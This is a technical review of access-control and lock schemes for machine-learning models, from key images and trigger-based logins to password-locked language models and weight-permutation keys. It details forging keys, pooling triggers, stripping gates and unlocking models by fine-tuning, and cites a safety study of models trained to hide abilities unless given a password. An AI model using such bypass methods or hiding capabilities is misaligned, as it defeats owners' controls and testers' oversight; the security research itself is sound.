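A digital signature gives the same protection with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. This suits a gate on a customer's machine. The gate contains only the public key, so a customer who takes it apart learns nothing that would help them make tokens.

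An owner who wants picture keys could combine the two ideas. The software would compute a tag from the user's string and the upper seven bits of every pixel, then write the string and the tag into the lowest bits. For a user with a two-digit number this takes 72 + 256 = 328 bits, and even a 28 × 28 grey image has 784 lowest bits. Changing the string or moving it to another picture would make the tag wrong. More simply, the owner could keep a list of the SHA-256 digests of the hundred issued files and refuse any file whose digest is not on it. That would stop every forgery described so far and make the decoding and classification checks unnecessary.

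In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the model-based check adds very little to a login, because the model doesn't use the string. It would make more sense to give users tokens and reserve the key images for ownership tests.

### Replay, sharing and revocation

A key image works for whoever has the file. Somebody who intercepts it or copies it from a user's laptop can submit it again and pass both checks, which is known as a replay attack. A basic signed token has the same weakness. Encrypting the connection protects both in transit, but not on the laptop.

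The standard defense against interception is a challenge, in which the server sends a random number it has never used before and the user's device signs it with a private key that stays on the device. A recording of the answer is useless at the next login because the number will be different. A fixed picture doesn't offer this protection because the user submits the same file each time.

None of this stops authorised users who want to share. Xue and colleagues list, as one threat, a group of users who work with outsiders to give many people access. A user in such a group can hand over the key image, lend out a device or forward other people's queries. The owner can limit the damage by issuing tokens that expire quickly and by looking for an identity that appears in two countries within an hour or sends far more queries than usual. This requires identities that users can't alter. A user who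 sells access can first change the 7 in one of Sun and colleagues' strings to a 6, so the evidence points to somebody else.

The same trick defeats revocation. The owner can delete "user fp7" from the list, but user 7 can come back as any of the other 99. To keep user 7 out, the owner would have to replace all the strings with unpredictable ones and issue new keys to everyone.

Revocation is even harder when the gate runs on the customer's machine, because the owner can't edit a list stored there. The gate could contact the owner's server before each session, but the customer may need to work offline or may block the connection. The gate could also refuse expired tokens, but the customer could get around this by turning back the machine's clock. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found that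 most work on access control for models does not discuss how to manage or revoke users' secrets. They consider this a significant omission, since researchers most often assume that the model will run on the customer's infrastructure or in an embedded device. They also found that only five of the eleven access-control schemes they compared came with experiments showing how well the scheme resists attack.

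### Customers who hold the weights

A customer with the weights can skip Sun and colleagues' login, and can also use the weights to get past the login of a hosted service that runs the same model. A program can start from any picture, calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise the score of the additional class, make them, and repeat until the model accepts the picture. The customer then writes a string into the picture, changing each pixel value by at most 1.

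There is good evidence that forging keys in this way is easy. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) reports that forged triggers worked 100% of the time on two well-known watermarking methods. The forgers needed little computing power and none of the original training data. After the models were trained further on a different task, the forged triggers worked slightly better than the real ones. Lee and colleagues describe one such attack, in which nearly invisible changes to pictures of apples make a CIFAR-10 model classify them as airplanes. These forgeries targeted ordinary classes, but the procedure is the same for an additional class.

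ACPT is no better protected, because the gate is only software wrapped around an unchanged model. A customer can remove the instruction that chooses between querying the model and returning a random class, or run the weights with standard tools. A signed token would not help, because the customer could remove the code that checks the signature. An external gate therefore can't achieve the aim of access control as Lederer and colleagues describe it, which is to make the model useless to unauthorised people even if they have a full and exact copy.

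Removing the gate also removes ACPT's means of tracing leaks. Fan and colleagues tested tracing by supposing that Bob had leaked a VGG-16 model. They logged in to the suspect copy with an apple key and then with a rabbit key, and each time submitted one picture from each of the ten classes. The model got 10% right after the apple key and 100% after the rabbit key, so they concluded that Bob was the source. Ten pictures are enough to tell random answers from good ones, but the test works only if Bob leaves his gate in place. If he deletes it, the copy answers everybody correctly and nothing in it connects it to him. He could also write a new gate that opens for apples, and the same test would then point to Alice.

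Fan and colleagues present the unchanged model as an advantage, because an owner can combine ACPT with an existing watermark. For tracing, each copy would need its own watermark, and that watermark, rather than ACPT, would identify the leaked copy. To control access after delivery, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Authority Backdoor*, build the access constraints directly into the model, so that a thief can't remove them by deleting a few lines of code.

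## Login keys built from triggers and adversarial images

The model in Sun and colleagues' scheme puts every key image in the same class, so its output doesn't help tell users apart. Two related schemes, both with Mingfu Xue as first author, keep the single login but use more of the model's response. One gives each user a different selection of triggers, and the other gives each user an image that the model classifies with a prescribed and unusually low confidence. Both schemes use the same weights for all users, so a leaked copy can't be traced to a particular user.

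### ADIP: a different selection of triggers for each user

*Active DNN IP protection* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that later papers call ADIP. According to Xue and colleagues' survey, the owner trains N triggers into one model and gives each user a small group of images that carry n of them, where n is less than N. These images produce moderate confidence. Only the owner has all N triggers, which together produce high confidence and so serve as proof of ownership.

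*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how to train a similar backdoor with three triggers, one for each colour channel of an image (red, green and blue). The attacker makes three copies of each chosen image, adds a different trigger to each copy and gives all the copies the same target label. The trained model assigns an image to the target class only if it has all three triggers.

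A simplified example shows how partial sets can give intermediate confidences. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into confidences with a formula called the softmax. Suppose that an image's true class has a raw score of 5, that each trigger adds 1 to the target class's score, and that the other classes are negligible. With k triggers, the confidence in the target class is

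e^k / (e^k + e^5)

The confidence is 2% for one trigger, 50% for five and 99% for ten. A stranger, a user with five triggers and the owner with ten would get clearly different results. But any five triggers give 50%, so in this example the owner would have to look at which triggers the images contain to tell which user is logging in.

*ActiveDaemon* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives ADIP's capacity as 252 users and calls this too few for practical use. It does not derive the number, but the figure is very probably based on giving each user 5 triggers from a set of 10, which allows exactly 252 combinations. No other fixed-size selection gives 252, apart from the trivial cases of choosing one trigger, or all but one, from a set of 252. Choosing 10 triggers from 20 would raise the capacity to 184,756, although the model would have to learn twice as many triggers. For a company with a few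 dozen business customers, 252 would already be more than enough.

Xue and colleagues tested ADIP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. It detected up to 100% of users' keys on all three datasets and accepted no forged keys. The triggers lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.52 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.61 on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose by 0.65. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of several schemes, a CIFAR-10 model protected by ADIP was about 92% accurate with the triggers and 12% without them.

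The owner's full set of triggers also survived attempts to remove it by an attacker who wanted to keep the model accurate. It worked every time after pruning, and 90%, 83% and 93% of the time after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. These figures are weak evidence about users' keys, which depend on a moderate confidence and so have less room for error. If fine-tuning made each trigger in the simplified example a fifth weaker, the owner's confidence would fall only from 99% to 95%, but a user's would fall from 50% to 27%. An owner who updates a hosted model might therefore have to issue new keys.

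### Extracting and pooling triggers

Ren and colleagues object that ADIP's triggers are visible, fixed and easy to extract, especially for somebody who has several authorised images and notices the same pattern in each. Their measurements only partly support the claim about visibility. On CIFAR-10, their own keys changed the images less than ADIP's on all four measures they used, but on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, ADIP's changed them less on three of the four. The fixed pattern is a more serious weakness. Ren and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence the model, and found that the ADIP model concentrated on the bottom of the image when the triggers were missing. An attacker could use such a map to work out where to look for the triggers.

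Users who can extract their triggers can also pool them. If each user has five of the ten triggers, most pairs of users hold seven or eight different triggers between them. Seven triggers make 21 possible keys and eight make 56, so the pair could log in as 19 or 54 other users. Every user also has one exact opposite, who holds the other five triggers, and together they could produce the owner's proof of ownership. The owner could prevent this by issuing only one key from each opposite pair, which would halve the capacity to 126 users, but three users might still collect all ten triggers.

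### ActiveGuard: a prescribed confidence

*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses keys that are not trained into the model. A good classifier usually gives a top score well above 0.50 to almost all ordinary images and most adversarial ones. Images classified with a confidence of only 0.30 are rare, so the owner can make such images on purpose and use them as keys.

Each key has a target class t and a target confidence c. To make one, the owner adapts a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change to an image x that moves it into class t. The search minimises

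‖x′ − x‖² + α · g(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(δ) + 1)

Here x′ is the finished key and δ is the set of numbers that the program adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the key close to the original image, and the constant α sets how much weight the second term gets. That term is

g(x′) = max(highest Z(x′)ₖ for k ≠ t − Z(x′)ₜ, 0) + |Z(x′)ₜ − c|

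where Z(x′)ₖ is the model's score for class k. The part before the plus sign comes from Carlini and Wagner. It is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and zero once t is in the lead. Xue and colleagues added the last part, which is zero only when the score for t equals c.

For example, suppose the owner wants to turn a handwritten 7 into a key with t = 4 and c = 0.30. At first the model scores the image 0.99 for 7 and almost 0 for 4, so g is about 0.99 + 0.30 = 1.29. The program changes the pixels until g is zero, for example when the scores are 0.30 for 4, 0.25 for 7 and a total of 0.45 for the other eight digits.

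This example treats Z as a confidence, but Xue and colleagues define it as the raw score before the softmax. Their formula does not work with raw scores, because a class's confidence also depends on the other classes' scores. If class 4 has a raw score of 0.30, its confidence is 0.10 when the other nine digits also score 0.30, but 0.96 when they each score −5. The keys in the experiments did reach the intended confidences, so the program presumably used confidences in the added term.

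### Assigning keys and logging in

The owner chooses T confidence levels and pairs each one with every one of the K classes. User number i·T + j gets class i and the j-th confidence level. The experiments used ten classes and three levels, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, giving 30 users. The altered 7 above would belong to user 4 × 3 + 2 = 14.

Xue and colleagues add a control layer to the end of the model, which handles logins as follows:

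1. It takes the highest confidence in the model's output for the submitted image.
2. It finds the nearest permitted level and calculates the difference.
3. If the difference is less than the tolerance ε, which was 0.01 in the experiments, the system reloads the model without the control layer and the user can query it normally.
4. Otherwise, the layer returns a random class.

A key for 0.30 therefore passes if the model's confidence is between 0.29 and 0.31. All ten classes are valid, so the class doesn't affect whether a key passes. It only helps identify the user.

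With a valid key, a LeNet-5 model was 99.15% accurate on handwritten digits, and a Wide Residual Network, a much larger model, was 91.46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Without one, their accuracies fell to 8.92% and 10%, which, like ACPT's low figures, reflect random answers. *ActiveGuard*, the journal version by Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), reports the same four accuracies.

To test authentication, Xue and colleagues made 100 keys for each of the 30 users on each dataset. On the digits, 26 of the 3,000 keys failed, and each user's pass rate was between 96% and 100%. Ten of those failures had the digit 4 as their target class. On CIFAR-10, 3 of the 3,000 keys failed, and each user's pass rate was 99% or 100%.

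These percentages don't measure how often real users would fail to log in. The owner can test each key before issuing it and replace any that fail, because a model with fixed weights gives practically the same confidence every time it processes the same file.

### Where the figure of 200 users comes from

Xue and colleagues calculate the maximum number of users by dividing the available range of confidences into intervals of width 2ε:

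K × (z₂ − z₁) / 2ε = 10 × (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.02 = 200

The lower limit, z₁, is 0.10 because ten confidences that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than that. The workshop version of *ActiveGuard*, by Xue, Sun and colleagues, lists the 20 levels as 0.10, 0.12 and so on up to 0.48. The lowest level is nearly unusable, since a top confidence of exactly 0.10 means all ten classes are tied. The owner could shift every level up by 0.01 to avoid the tie.

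A tighter tolerance allows more users, but fewer of the keys the program produces will be accurate enough. The table shows estimates of how many will be, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and that 99% of them are smaller than 0.01, which is roughly the result on the digits.

| Tolerance | Maximum users | Estimated share of new keys that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 | 100 | almost 100% |
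| ±0.01 | 200 | 99% |
| ±0.005 | 400 | 80% |
| ±0.001 | 2,000 | 20% |

Even at a 20% success rate, the owner would need only about five attempts per user. It is harder to keep the model's confidence in a key stable after the key is issued, because compressing the image or updating the model could easily shift that confidence by more than 0.001.

Such shifts also do more harm when the levels are close together. In the experiments the levels were 0.10 apart, so a key for 0.30 that drifted to 0.312 would fail. With 200 users the next level is 0.32, so the same key would log the user in as somebody else. The tests with 30 users therefore do not show that the scheme can tell 200 users apart.

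A full system would also admit more strangers. The three levels in the experiments, each with a tolerance of ±0.01, cover 0.06 of a range 0.40 wide, or 15%. Two hundred users cover practically all of it, so almost any image with a top confidence below 0.50 would pass as some user's key. If stray images were spread evenly over the range, between six and seven times as many would pass as with three levels. A tighter tolerance helps only if the owner leaves gaps between the levels instead of filling the extra space with new users.

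### The forgery test

Xue and colleagues tried three kinds of forged key, with 10,000 images of each kind on each dataset. One kind was ordinary test images. Another came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. The third came from the original Carlini–Wagner attack. They report success rates from 0.01% to 0.10%, which correspond to these numbers of accepted images:

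| Forged keys (10,000 of each) | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM images | 10 | 2 |
| Carlini–Wagner images | 1 | 5 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that ActiveGuard resists forgery, but all six attempts had at least one image accepted. The test images are public, so an outsider who submitted all 10,000 to either model would have got in. A limit on failed logins would stop this, but it would have to be strict, because at the highest success rate one forged image in a thousand works.

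The rates for ordinary images may also be unusually low because the tasks are easy. A classifier choosing among hundreds of similar species, or given blurred photographs, will more often have a top confidence below 0.50. Some ordinary queries would then unlock the model by accident.

More importantly, the forgers did not know how the system works. Xue and colleagues attribute the low rates to this, saying that an adversary who doesn't know the mechanism or its settings cannot construct a suitable image. Standard adversarial attacks are designed to make the model choose a wrong class, not to produce a confidence of 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40. The test therefore measures how often such images land in the right range by chance.

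### An attacker who knows the mechanism

An attacker who knows the mechanism and can see confidence scores has a much easier task. They can make small changes to an image, keep the ones that move the top score towards a permitted level, and stop when it is close enough. The owner performs the same search but can calculate the best changes from the weights, whereas the attacker has to find them by repeated queries.

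An outsider who receives only random classes gets no such guidance, but an authorised user might, because the system removes the control layer after login. If the service then returns confidence scores, the user can submit their own key, see its class and confidence, and work out how the owner assigns the rest. The user would have at most 200 combinations of class and confidence to try to reproduce, and a successful forgery would put another user's name in the owner's records.

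The owner could slow the attacker down by returning only the predicted class, without the scores. But a user could still look for images on the border between two classes, where a tiny change to the image changes the prediction. The two leading classes have almost equal confidence there, so neither can be much above 0.50, and both are below it if the other classes have an appreciable share. In a system with 200 users, many such images would match somebody's key.

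Xue and colleagues did not test an informed attacker, and they wrote in their 2023 survey that research on attacking or bypassing access control was still lacking.

A customer who holds the weights doesn't need a forged key. The control layer comes after the finished classifier, so the customer can delete it as easily as ACPT's gate.

### The owner's mark and model updates

ActiveGuard's keys do not distinguish the owner from a user, so Xue and colleagues also hide a 13-digit number in the weights as an ownership watermark. During training, they push 13 chosen weights towards values that stand for the digits. In LeNet-5, 0.10 stands for 0 and 0.45 for 9, with the other digits evenly spaced between them. The number survived 50 epochs of fine-tuning in both models. In the larger model it also survived the removal of 90% of the weights, but in LeNet-5 it failed at 50%, because pruning removes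 the smallest weights first, and those stood for low digits. A second number with no digit below 3 survived 90% pruning in LeNet-5.

Their fine-tuning and pruning tests cover only this number, not the users' keys. The keys are probably far more fragile, since each works only if one confidence stays within 0.01 of its target. An owner who retrains the model will probably have to make new keys for everyone, but can add a user between updates without any training.

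ADIP and ActiveGuard also let an intruder use the model normally after one successful login. In *SSAT*, Xue, Wu and colleagues later moved the key into every query.

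## Models that answer correctly only when the query carries a key

A login check doesn't protect a model after login, and a customer who holds the weights can delete the check. An owner can avoid both problems by training the model to need a key in every query. The owner trains it on images that carry a key and have correct labels, and on plain images with wrong labels, so it learns to classify only the images with a key correctly. The access control is then part of the weights, so it works offline and there is no separate check to remove.

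The key can be as simple as a fixed patch of pixels. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) describes one such lock, M-LOCK. On images of German traffic signs that carried the patch, the locked model was almost as accurate as an unprotected one, but its accuracy fell to 1.3% without the patch. Every user has the same patch, so it can't be used to identify individual users, and anyone who sees a few keyed images can copy the patch.

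### ActiveDaemon: a different key for every image

In ActiveDaemon, Ren and colleagues replace the fixed pattern with faint noise that depends on both the user and the image. The user's software makes the noise as follows:

1. It takes the user's eight-character string, such as "fc35ScrQ", which is 64 bits long. A standard error-correcting code adds 63 check bits, for a total of 127. The owner can later recover the string even if up to 10 of the 127 bits have flipped.
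2. It spreads the 127 bits over a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, 224 × 224 pixels with three values each.
3. It feeds the grid and the image together into an encoder. This is a U-Net, a type of network that takes in an image and produces another of the same size. Here the output is the noise.
4. It blends the noise into the image:

x_key = (1 − λ) · x + λ · E(x, s)

Here x is the plain image, s is the string, E is the encoder and λ sets the strength of the noise. A second network, the decoder, reads the bits from the finished image. The owner trains the encoder and decoder together, rewarding correct recovery of the bits and penalising visible changes to the image. A third network tries to detect which images contain a string, which pushes the encoder to hide the strings better.

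The owner then trains the classifier. The owner adds keys made from random strings to about a fifth of the training images, which keep their true labels. The rest have no key and, in the main experiments, all get the same label, whatever they show. The owner can also add ordinary noise to some of the images without keys, so that the classifier learns to distinguish noise from a key.

Ren and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

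| Task | Unprotected model | Locked, with key | Locked, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41 | 92.36 | 11.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.79 | 72.91 | 2.33 |
| ImageNet (400 classes) | 76.73 | 75.39 | 1.91 |
| German traffic signs | 98.67 | 96.04 | 2.89 |

The 11.30% on CIFAR-10 is about what a model would score by giving every image the same label, since each class makes up 10% of the test images. The lock lowers accuracy for authorised users by about one percentage point on three of the tasks and by 2.63 points on traffic signs.

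The decoder recovered between 98.5% and 99.9% of the bits for the 18 strings that Ren and colleagues report. At 98.5%, if errors are independent and not corrected, all 64 bits of a string would be correct only 38% of the time. If the figures are from before error correction, the check bits solve this problem, because 127 bits would contain about two errors on average and the code can correct ten.

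Strings of eight letters and digits allow 36^8 users, or about 2.8 trillion, and using all 64 bits in any combination allows 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. ADIP allowed only 252 users. The two larger numbers count possible strings, and no experiment tests close to that many, but they are believable because the classifier trains on random strings and learns what keys look like in general, not individual keys. The owner can therefore add a user without retraining.

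This also means that the classifier can't block any user. The owner of a hosted service can decode each string and check it against a list of current users. But on a customer's machine, the model works just as well with a revoked string or one the owner never assigned.

### Wrong keys and forged keys

Ren and colleagues tried several ways of querying the model without a proper key. Random noise gave 10.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.25% on ImageNet, no better than chance. Noise the encoder had made for a different image did hardly better, at 12.54% and 0.27%. Someone who intercepts a keyed image can therefore resubmit it, but can't transfer its key to a new image. This is an improvement on M-LOCK and on the key images used for logins.

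Ren and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the original training data, knows that some pattern unlocks the model, and searches for one that raises its accuracy. The attacker's best result was 47.66% accuracy on ImageNet. An authorised user gets about 75%, and chance on 400 classes is 0.25%, so the attacker recovered well over half of the model's accuracy without a key. Ren and colleagues still present this as a failure for the attacker, and the forged images did not look like real keyed ones.

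Another of their experiments may point to an easier attack. They report that the ImageNet model was 74.28% accurate when unlocked with an encoder trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.53% with the encoder trained on ImageNet. They consider this an advantage because an owner can reuse one encoder for several models. But if the two encoders were trained independently, an outsider might also be able to unlock the model by training a third with the published code. They did not test this attack.

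### Wrong answers that give away the right one

A locked model can reveal the right answers even if its owner has made it wrong as often as possible. Suppose a ten-class model answers every image that lacks the key with the next class on the list. It calls a cat a deer and a deer a dog, and it returns to the start of the list for the last class, calling a truck an airplane. Its accuracy is zero, but a thief needs only a few labelled pictures to notice the rule, and can then get every answer right by moving each one back by one place.

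Ren and colleagues tested this kind of training. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy without a key to 2.38%, which looks much better than 11.30%. They nonetheless advise against it, because accuracy below 1/N on a task with N classes means that the answers reveal something about the true labels. The right measure is the mutual information between the true class Y and the model's answer A:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

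H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the answer, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The "next class" answer removes all of it, so it reveals 3.32 bits. A model that always answers "airplane" reveals nothing, although it is right a tenth of the time. Ren and colleagues recommend giving all plain images either the same label or random labels.

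### Entering another user's string

In ActiveDaemon, the owner trains one encoder, which takes the string as an input, and distributes it to all authorised users. A user who has the encoder can therefore enter any other user's string. The classifier will accept the resulting key, and the decoder will report the other user's name. Ren and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the design. They say they are exploring a mechanism against former staff and legitimate users who steal or expose the scheme.

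An owner who hosts the model could prevent impersonation by having users log in normally and checking that the decoded string matches their account. Ren and colleagues suggest such a two-step check, and they also describe running the encoder on the server for users with weak devices. In both cases the login establishes who the user is, so the hidden string adds little.

SSAT, by Xue and colleagues, also uses a U-Net to add a faint, image-specific key. SSAT trains the classifier on keyed images with correct labels and plain images with wrong ones. The U-Net's output images contain a unique fingerprint, which the owner can extract to identify the user. This suggests that the owner gives each user a separate U-Net with that user's fingerprint fixed inside it, instead of letting users enter one. If so, a user could impersonate another only by obtaining that person's U-Net or working out how to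 change the fingerprint in their own.

How hard the string is to change depends on how the owner fixes it in place. If the program stores it as a separate constant, a skilled user could find and replace it. If training has blended it into the encoder's weights, the user would probably have to retrain the encoder, and would need a way to check that the new string decodes correctly.

SSAT's model was 97.67% accurate for authorised users and 1.00% for others. The owner identified the right user every time on both ImageNet and a collection of faces from YouTube. Xue and colleagues also report that the scheme withstood fine-tuning, pruning, attempts to reverse-engineer the key, and JPEG compression, which would probably destroy the strings in Sun and colleagues' key images. A user can still lend the encoder to a friend, and the string will then identify the user rather than the friend.

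### Authority Backdoor: a key from the hardware

An owner could try to prevent lending by tying the key to one machine. Yang and colleagues propose making the trigger from a hardware fingerprint, the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip respond differently to the same signal. In their experiments, the trigger was a pattern of 3 × 3 pixels. A ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10 was 94.13% accurate with the trigger and 6.02% without it, while an unprotected model reached 94.23%.

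The lock was less complete on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of model was still 13.74% accurate without the trigger, compared with 1% for guessing. The hardware also protects less than it seems to, because the chip's output ends up as a small pattern in the image. Anyone who sees the pattern can copy it, even though nobody can copy the chip.

A thief who has the weights doesn't even need to see it. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the image. The altered image is

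x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program adjusts m and Δ until the model classifies labelled pictures correctly, with a penalty for large masks. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 6.02% to 94.26% according to their table of results, or to 91.84% according to their text. Either figure means that the lock failed completely, and the attacker never changed the weights. Two standard tools for finding backdoors had restored only 31% and 35%, because they look for a pattern that sends every image to the same class, and this trigger doesn't do that.

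Yang and colleagues responded with randomised smoothing. The owner trains the model on images with heavy random noise. To classify an image, the system then makes many noisy copies of it, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p among the noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, R is about 0.76, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The hope is that a small forged trigger will no longer be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

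With σ = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the forged trigger gave 14.18% accuracy, about the same as no trigger, but accuracy for authorised users fell from 94.13% to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, an unprotected model reached 56.27%, while accuracy for authorised users fell to 18.52%, which few customers would accept.

The mathematical guarantee is also limited, because the genuine trigger must be larger than R to change the model's answers, and the guarantee does not cover forgeries of that size. Yang and colleagues write that "the same adaptive trigger" no longer works, but it is unclear whether the attacker searched again after the owner added the noise. A thief who holds the weights could also skip the voting and attack the underlying network directly.

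The way Yang and colleagues chose the wrong labels creates a further problem. They gave each plain image a random label from every class except the correct one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 a confidence of 1/9 and the correct class a confidence of zero, so a thief could find the correct class by picking the lowest score. The actual model is far from perfect, but its accuracy of 6.02% is below the 10% expected from blind guessing, so its answers do contain some information about the true class. Choosing labels from all ten classes would remove the problem but make the accuracy figure less impressive.

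### Removing a lock by further training

A thief with some labelled data can also try to remove the lock by fine-tuning the model. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models for 50 epochs, but on different datasets than the models were built for. For instance, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 34.22% with keys and 26.43% without. They concluded that the thief would hardly get correct predictions.

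This leaves the main threat untested. Someone who steals a CIFAR-10 classifier most likely wants to classify the same kinds of things, and would collect labelled pictures of animals and vehicles. The results also show that fine-tuning erodes the lock. The gap between keyed and plain images, originally 81 points on CIFAR-10, fell to 8 in this example. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning deserves further study.

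*LymphNode* (2026) reports a more relevant test. An attacker with 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data fine-tuned several locked models for 50 epochs. This raised the models' accuracy to between 52% and 55%, compared with about 95% for the original model. Two of the locks used triggers, much like M-LOCK. Another used passports, secret inputs that special layers in the network need to calculate some of their settings.

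This looks moderately good for the locks, but the attack was probably weak. A new network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images can usually do better than 55%. Either the attack's settings were poor, or the locks had made the weights a worse starting point for training than random numbers. In the second case, the stolen model would be of little use to the thief, as the owner wants, but testing a single learning rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

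Other locks have been less effective. *Deep-Lock* (2020) cites results for an earlier scheme that relies on a key stored in trusted hardware. Fine-tuning brought the accuracy of the earlier scheme's locked models back up to 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10.

Researchers have mostly tested passports in other ways. In *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), random passports gave 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, no better than guessing, but a stronger kind of forgery reached 44% on CIFAR-100 with one network and 35% with another. The fine-tuning experiments there, like those in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020), moved the model to a new dataset and mainly tested whether the owner's signature survived. It usually did, which helps to prove ownership but doesn't show that the lock still worked. Passports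 also make models larger. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, they increased one model from 2.5 million weights to 9 million.

Yang and colleagues did fine-tune on the original task, after adding a step to the owner's training that penalises correct answers on plain images. Accuracy on plain images stayed below 1%, but the attacker had only 100 images, ten per class, and trained for ten epochs. Most attackers who failed with 100 images would try more. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the model has evidently learned to recognise the correct class in order to avoid it. An attacker might therefore get correct answers without any training by choosing the class with the lowest score.

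*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that owners also weaken most locks when they fine-tune their models, because these locks assume the weights will never change after delivery. It proposes confining updates to the secret part of the model so that the public part stays locked.

### Language models that wait for a password

The same idea applies easily to a language model because the key can be a phrase in the prompt. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) put "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. For the other 10%, they left the questions unchanged and replaced the answers with "Sorry, I don't know." They aimed to protect a company whose access key for a hosted model has leaked.

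On multiple-choice questions, most of the locked models answered almost nothing without the phrase. GPT-4o mini, which Su and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, answered 98% of one set of questions with the phrase and 1% without it. But in medical conversations, it still answered 19% of questions without the phrase.

Some of the locks also opened to similar phrases. When the wake word was "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" all worked at least 99.8% of the time, and the unrelated word "Spark" worked 33% of the time. Invented wake words were harder to open with similar ones, but "EtherealMind" still opened the model locked with "SylphicMind" 99.8% of the time. Su and colleagues recommend including the model's name in the phrase, which makes it easier to guess. Since all users share one phrase, it can't be used to identify who is asking.

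*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses three keys, one each for general questions, code and mathematics. Added software scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the output unless the right key is present. The right key unlocked its kind of question 91% to 96% of the time, and a wrong key did so at most 10% of the time. The main accuracy tests had only about 20 examples each, and the software slowed the models by about 40%. The keys distinguish kinds of work rather than people. Khan states that the scheme assumes nobody can bypass the added software, but a customer who runs the model can.

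The best evidence on how long such locks last comes from research on safety testing, not on protecting models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety testers could uncover a model's hidden abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

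Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance easily. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password, training on one subject often unlocked the others as well. If an owner gives each user a separate password, someone who breaks the lock for one password may well break it for all of them.

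Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether a lock lasts longer if it is present from the start of training. In very small models that learned to combine simple functions, removing such a lock took two to four times as many examples as removing one added later, though still few. They made no special effort to build a durable lock, so a determined owner could probably do somewhat better.

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) concludes that passwords are unsuitable for selling access to particular abilities. Customers can share them, attackers may extract them from the weights, and the owner has to retrain the model for each new customer or feature. Locket instead relies on the provider's ordinary accounts. For each customer, the server attaches small add-on networks that make the model refuse whatever the customer hasn't paid for. In tests, the model refused all requests for locked features,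 and attacks meant to bypass the refusals succeeded less than 5% of the time. This works only on a hosted service, since anyone with the weights could leave out the add-ons.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, apply the key to the model's weights instead of the prompt. The key is a list of swaps between parts of the network, affecting about 5% of the weights. Anyone can download the model and use it as it is, but a user with the key can make the swaps to get a second model with extra abilities.

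The owner has to plan for this from the beginning, because swapping parts of a finished model ruins it. El Feghali and colleagues first trained both arrangements on the same English text, then trained the swapped arrangement on private material, with a penalty for any change in the public one's behaviour. With the key, a model of 650 million weights learned Spanish, while the public arrangement did not improve at it. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies that the public arrangement could not recall at all.

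El Feghali and colleagues attacked the smaller model in several ways. An attacker who knew up to 90% of the swaps recovered almost nothing. Another attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies for 100 epochs, and the model learned those but none of the other half. They contrast this with the password-locked models, which could be unlocked with a few examples.

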